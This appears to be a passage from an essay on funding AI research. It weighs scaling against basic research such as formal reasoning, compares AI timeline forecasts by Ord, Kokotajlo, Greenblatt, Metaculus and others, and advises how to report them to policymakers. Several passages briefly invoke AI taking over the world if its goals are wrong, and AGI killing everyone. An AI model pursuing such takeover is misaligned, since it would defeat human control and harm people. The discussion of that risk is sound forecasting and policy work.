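Others share Sutskever's worry that everyone is doing the same thing. One of the 17 chapters in AAAI's 2025 report is about the diversity of research approaches. Elsewhere in the report, the panel describes researchers moving to companies, which have the expensive hardware, and says that formal reasoning is "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI. Programs that use formal reasoning derive conclusions that are certain to follow from what they are given, whereas language models can reason plausibly but can't guarantee this. Engineers use formal reasoning programs to check computer chips and communication protocols.

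The panel sees considerable promise in combining learning and reasoning, and 77 percent of the members who answered the survey's questions on reasoning rated it as very important. University researchers have a stake in this view, because few of them can afford to train a frontier model, but the mathematical results of 2026 support it. A language model found the proofs, and Lean, which came out of the less fashionable tradition of formal reasoning, checked many of them. If all the money for formal reasoning had gone into larger models, those models would have been less useful.

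Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" describes how general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten carefully designed ones, which is a reason for caution about funding alternatives to scaling. A funder who backed many alternatives in any past decade would have spent most of the money on methods that lost out. However, as Benson-Tilsen points out, somebody still has to invent the general methods. This history therefore favours research into methods that could use a great deal of compute, and funders should probably support formal reasoning mainly in combination with such methods.

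Laboratories can also reply that they already fund new ideas. OpenAI developed reasoning models itself, and in 2024 it used only about a tenth of its research compute on final training runs. If much of the rest counts as basic research, the imbalance is smaller than in the example. If 75 percent of spending went to scaling and 25 percent to basic research, someone who gives scaling a 60 percent chance of being enough would expect the next dollar to do only twice as much good in basic research as in scaling.

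Outsiders can't tell how much of that work is a search for new ideas about learning and how much is tuning. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin about whether AI could drive its own improvement, Ord distinguished hill climbing, or making one small improvement after another, from rare creative ideas such as connectionism (building intelligence from networks of simple units). Companies have strong reasons to pay for hill climbing because it improves the next release. They have less reason to pay for an idea that may take ten years and that competitors could then copy. Public or charitable funders can probably add most by funding the search for such ideas.

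### The danger of finding the missing ideas

The case for working on both scaling and fundamental research holds only if finding the missing ideas would be good. Benson-Tilsen thinks ideas are missing but doesn't want anyone to find them, because he expects AGI to kill everyone if it arrives and sees no good reason to believe that current alignment ideas would work. He supports moratoria on research that makes AI more capable. He also wants work on enhancing human intelligence, so that more capable people could solve alignment first.

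Someone less pessimistic than he is can still see the danger. Patel described to Sutskever what might happen if a company built a system that learned on the job as well as a person. Copies could learn every job in the economy at once and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do. The result would in effect be superintelligent, even if it never improved its own program. The company couldn't keep the advance to itself for long. Sutskever thinks a successful release would show competitors that something different was possible, though not how to do it, and they would start trying to work it out. They would already own the large computers needed to run it.

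For a single funder, though, refusing to support basic research may achieve little. A funder who puts 60 percent on scaling being enough thinks dangerous systems will probably arrive without new ideas, so holding back can help only in the other 40 percent of cases. Even then, other people would probably find the ideas. In the earlier model, one missing idea had a 75 percent chance of being in use by 2040 without help from AI. A delay could still be valuable if alignment researchers used the time well, but a universal moratorium would achieve far more than one funder's restraint.

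Some basic research might also make AI safer. Sutskever suggested that an AI's unreliable grasp of human values may be a case of poor generalisation, though he said such questions can't yet be answered. If he is right, one discovery could make systems both safer and much more powerful, and a funder couldn't get the added safety without the added power. Someone who mainly fears AI should therefore want more basic research only where it would help people understand or control systems much more than it would help the systems learn.

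### How much time a long project has

Basic research often takes years to pay off, so its value depends on when transformative AI arrives. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) argues that nobody should plan around a single date. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Part of his definition of transformative AI is that it could take over the world if its goals were wrong.

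Ord's main reason for keeping a wide range of dates is that well-informed experts still disagree after years of seeing the same evidence. To hold a narrow range, you would have to think that hardly any of those who disagree with you understand the question better than you do. Suppose one expert gives a 70 percent chance of transformative AI by 2032 and another gives 10 percent. Someone who trusts them equally should say 40 percent, and should spread the remaining 60 percent over the later dates each expert considers possible.

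His other reason is that the experts' own probability distributions are wide. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI very soon, and he thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gives only a 27 percent chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

However, Benson-Tilsen warns that a consensus can be wrong because people defer to one another, in which case the range of published opinion may be too narrow. That would be a reason to use an even wider distribution than Ord's, or to give more weight to people who worked independently.

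Ord thinks a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and he once assumed it was too late to start another. But he gives only a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so a book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. By the same reasoning, a project that takes until 2038 keeps half its value. On Kokotajlo's distribution, a five-year project would keep a little less than half, although the capability he forecasts might not immediately make the project useless.

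A 20 percent loss is often small compared with the differences between projects. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI's arrival. He counts foundational research and founding new fields among these options. He adds that the world may look very different by 2035, with different leading companies and methods, so work that depends on today's details will tend to lose value. For AI research, this favours studying learning in general over studying one current design.

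### Whether to prepare mainly for early arrival

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with many of Ord's points but not with what seemed to follow from them. He thinks most people trying to make AI go well should concentrate on scenarios where it arrives early, because their work would do more good in those scenarios. His reasons are that fewer people are working on the problem now, AI that arrives early is more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. He gives a 25 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50 percent chance that it will within five.

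The disagreement is partly about how much good each kind of work can do and partly about these probabilities. Suppose work aimed at the next five years is useless if transformative AI comes later, and long-term work is useless if it comes sooner. With Ord's one in five chance that it comes within five years, the near-term work is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good in that case as the long-term work would do in the other. With a 50 percent chance, it only has to do more good than the long-term work.

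Greenblatt adds that work aimed at early arrival tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. If early-focused work would do half as much good as long-term work in the late scenario, Ord's threshold falls from four to two. Some safety work, such as testing systems that companies are about to release, seems able to meet the lower threshold.

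Some researchers question whether work on early scenarios has more leverage. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts that these scenarios are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI taking over, but argues that this doesn't settle the question. Ord told Wiblin that work on early arrival has special advantages, but he still wants a balanced portfolio. He suspects that people who work on AI risk are already betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. Greenblatt's advice could be right for one person choosing a job but bad for the community if everyone followed it.

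Both men are discussing how to make AI's arrival go well. The reasons for leverage apply much less to research that would make AI arrive sooner.

### How wide the forecasts are

The spread of a forecast often matters more than its middle date, though people usually compare the middle dates. The table includes the latest forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, published in June 2026, and from Metaculus, as of July.

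| Forecaster | What is forecast | Middle date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | About 2031 | 25% by about 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | 2032 | Differs by question (see below) |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% interval from 2029 to 2126 |
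| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 20% chance that it doesn't come before 2100 |
| Benson-Tilsen | AGI that affects the world as humanity does | About 2075 | 3–10% in the 10 to 15 years after 2023 |

Kokotajlo's interval contains every middle date in the table except Benson-Tilsen's. His 80 percent interval for superintelligence, a higher bar, runs from 2027 to 2195, and Eli Lifland's runs from 2028 to 2165. Both work at the AI Futures Project, and they are much less certain than its reputation for predicting imminent AGI suggests.

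The Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century. If there is an 80 percent chance of that, and half of it falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 percent, so the overall median must be later. This calculation is rough because the institute reports the median answer to each question separately.

Metaculus's median forecast is August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general system, so changing the definition moves the date by about four years. The table omits Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years because he didn't say whether it was, for example, a 50 or an 80 percent interval.

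### Reporting a forecast to a minister or a funder

A forecaster who gives a minister a single year will probably mislead them. Ord points out that if Kokotajlo summarised his distribution as "four years", nearly everyone would hear "between three and five". Many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, even though its authors saw 2027 as an early but plausible date by the time it came out. Ord fears that when 2027 passes without the events in the scenario, people will dismiss the authors' other warnings too.

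It is better to give probabilities for the periods in which the minister can act. Kokotajlo's distribution implies a 28 percent chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that and 24 percent later. Even in the most likely term, arrival is less likely than not. For a less patient audience, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. That summary fits Kokotajlo's forecast and barely fits Ord's, but it misrepresents the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, so a careful forecaster would add that many experts expect arrival later.

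The forecaster should also explain what they expect to arrive. One reader complained that Ord's examples of transformative AI were vague and could happen years apart. Ord replied that a precise milestone, such as AI that can do 99 percent of remote jobs, raises questions about the last 1 percent that hardly matter to a government. A minister with a deadline for safety rules needs to know when AI could become dangerous, which they can't learn from the date of a benchmark. It also helps to say whether the numbers already account for other people's opinions. Greenblatt usually leaves those opinions out of his, to avoid a chain of people copying one another. Including them would make his distribution a bit wider and move its median later.

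Ord warns officials not to pick whichever date they like best from a wide range of possible dates. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns them not to wait until the experts agree, because that may not happen until the events have begun, when only crude responses will be left.

A funder considering a research project needs to know the chance that transformative AI arrives before the project produces a result, and the chance that anyone will need that result. These chances are related, so the funder should not simply multiply them. Suppose a search for a missing idea will take five years, with a 20 percent chance that transformative AI arrives first and a 40 percent chance that scaling will need the idea. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.4 gives a 32 percent chance that the idea is both needed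 and in time. But if transformative AI arrives within five years, it will most likely be because scaling was enough. Suppose that accounts for 18 of the 20 percentage points. The idea is then needed but late in only 2 percent of cases, and needed and in time in 38 percent. A forecaster who reports only the date therefore makes this kind of research look less valuable than it is.
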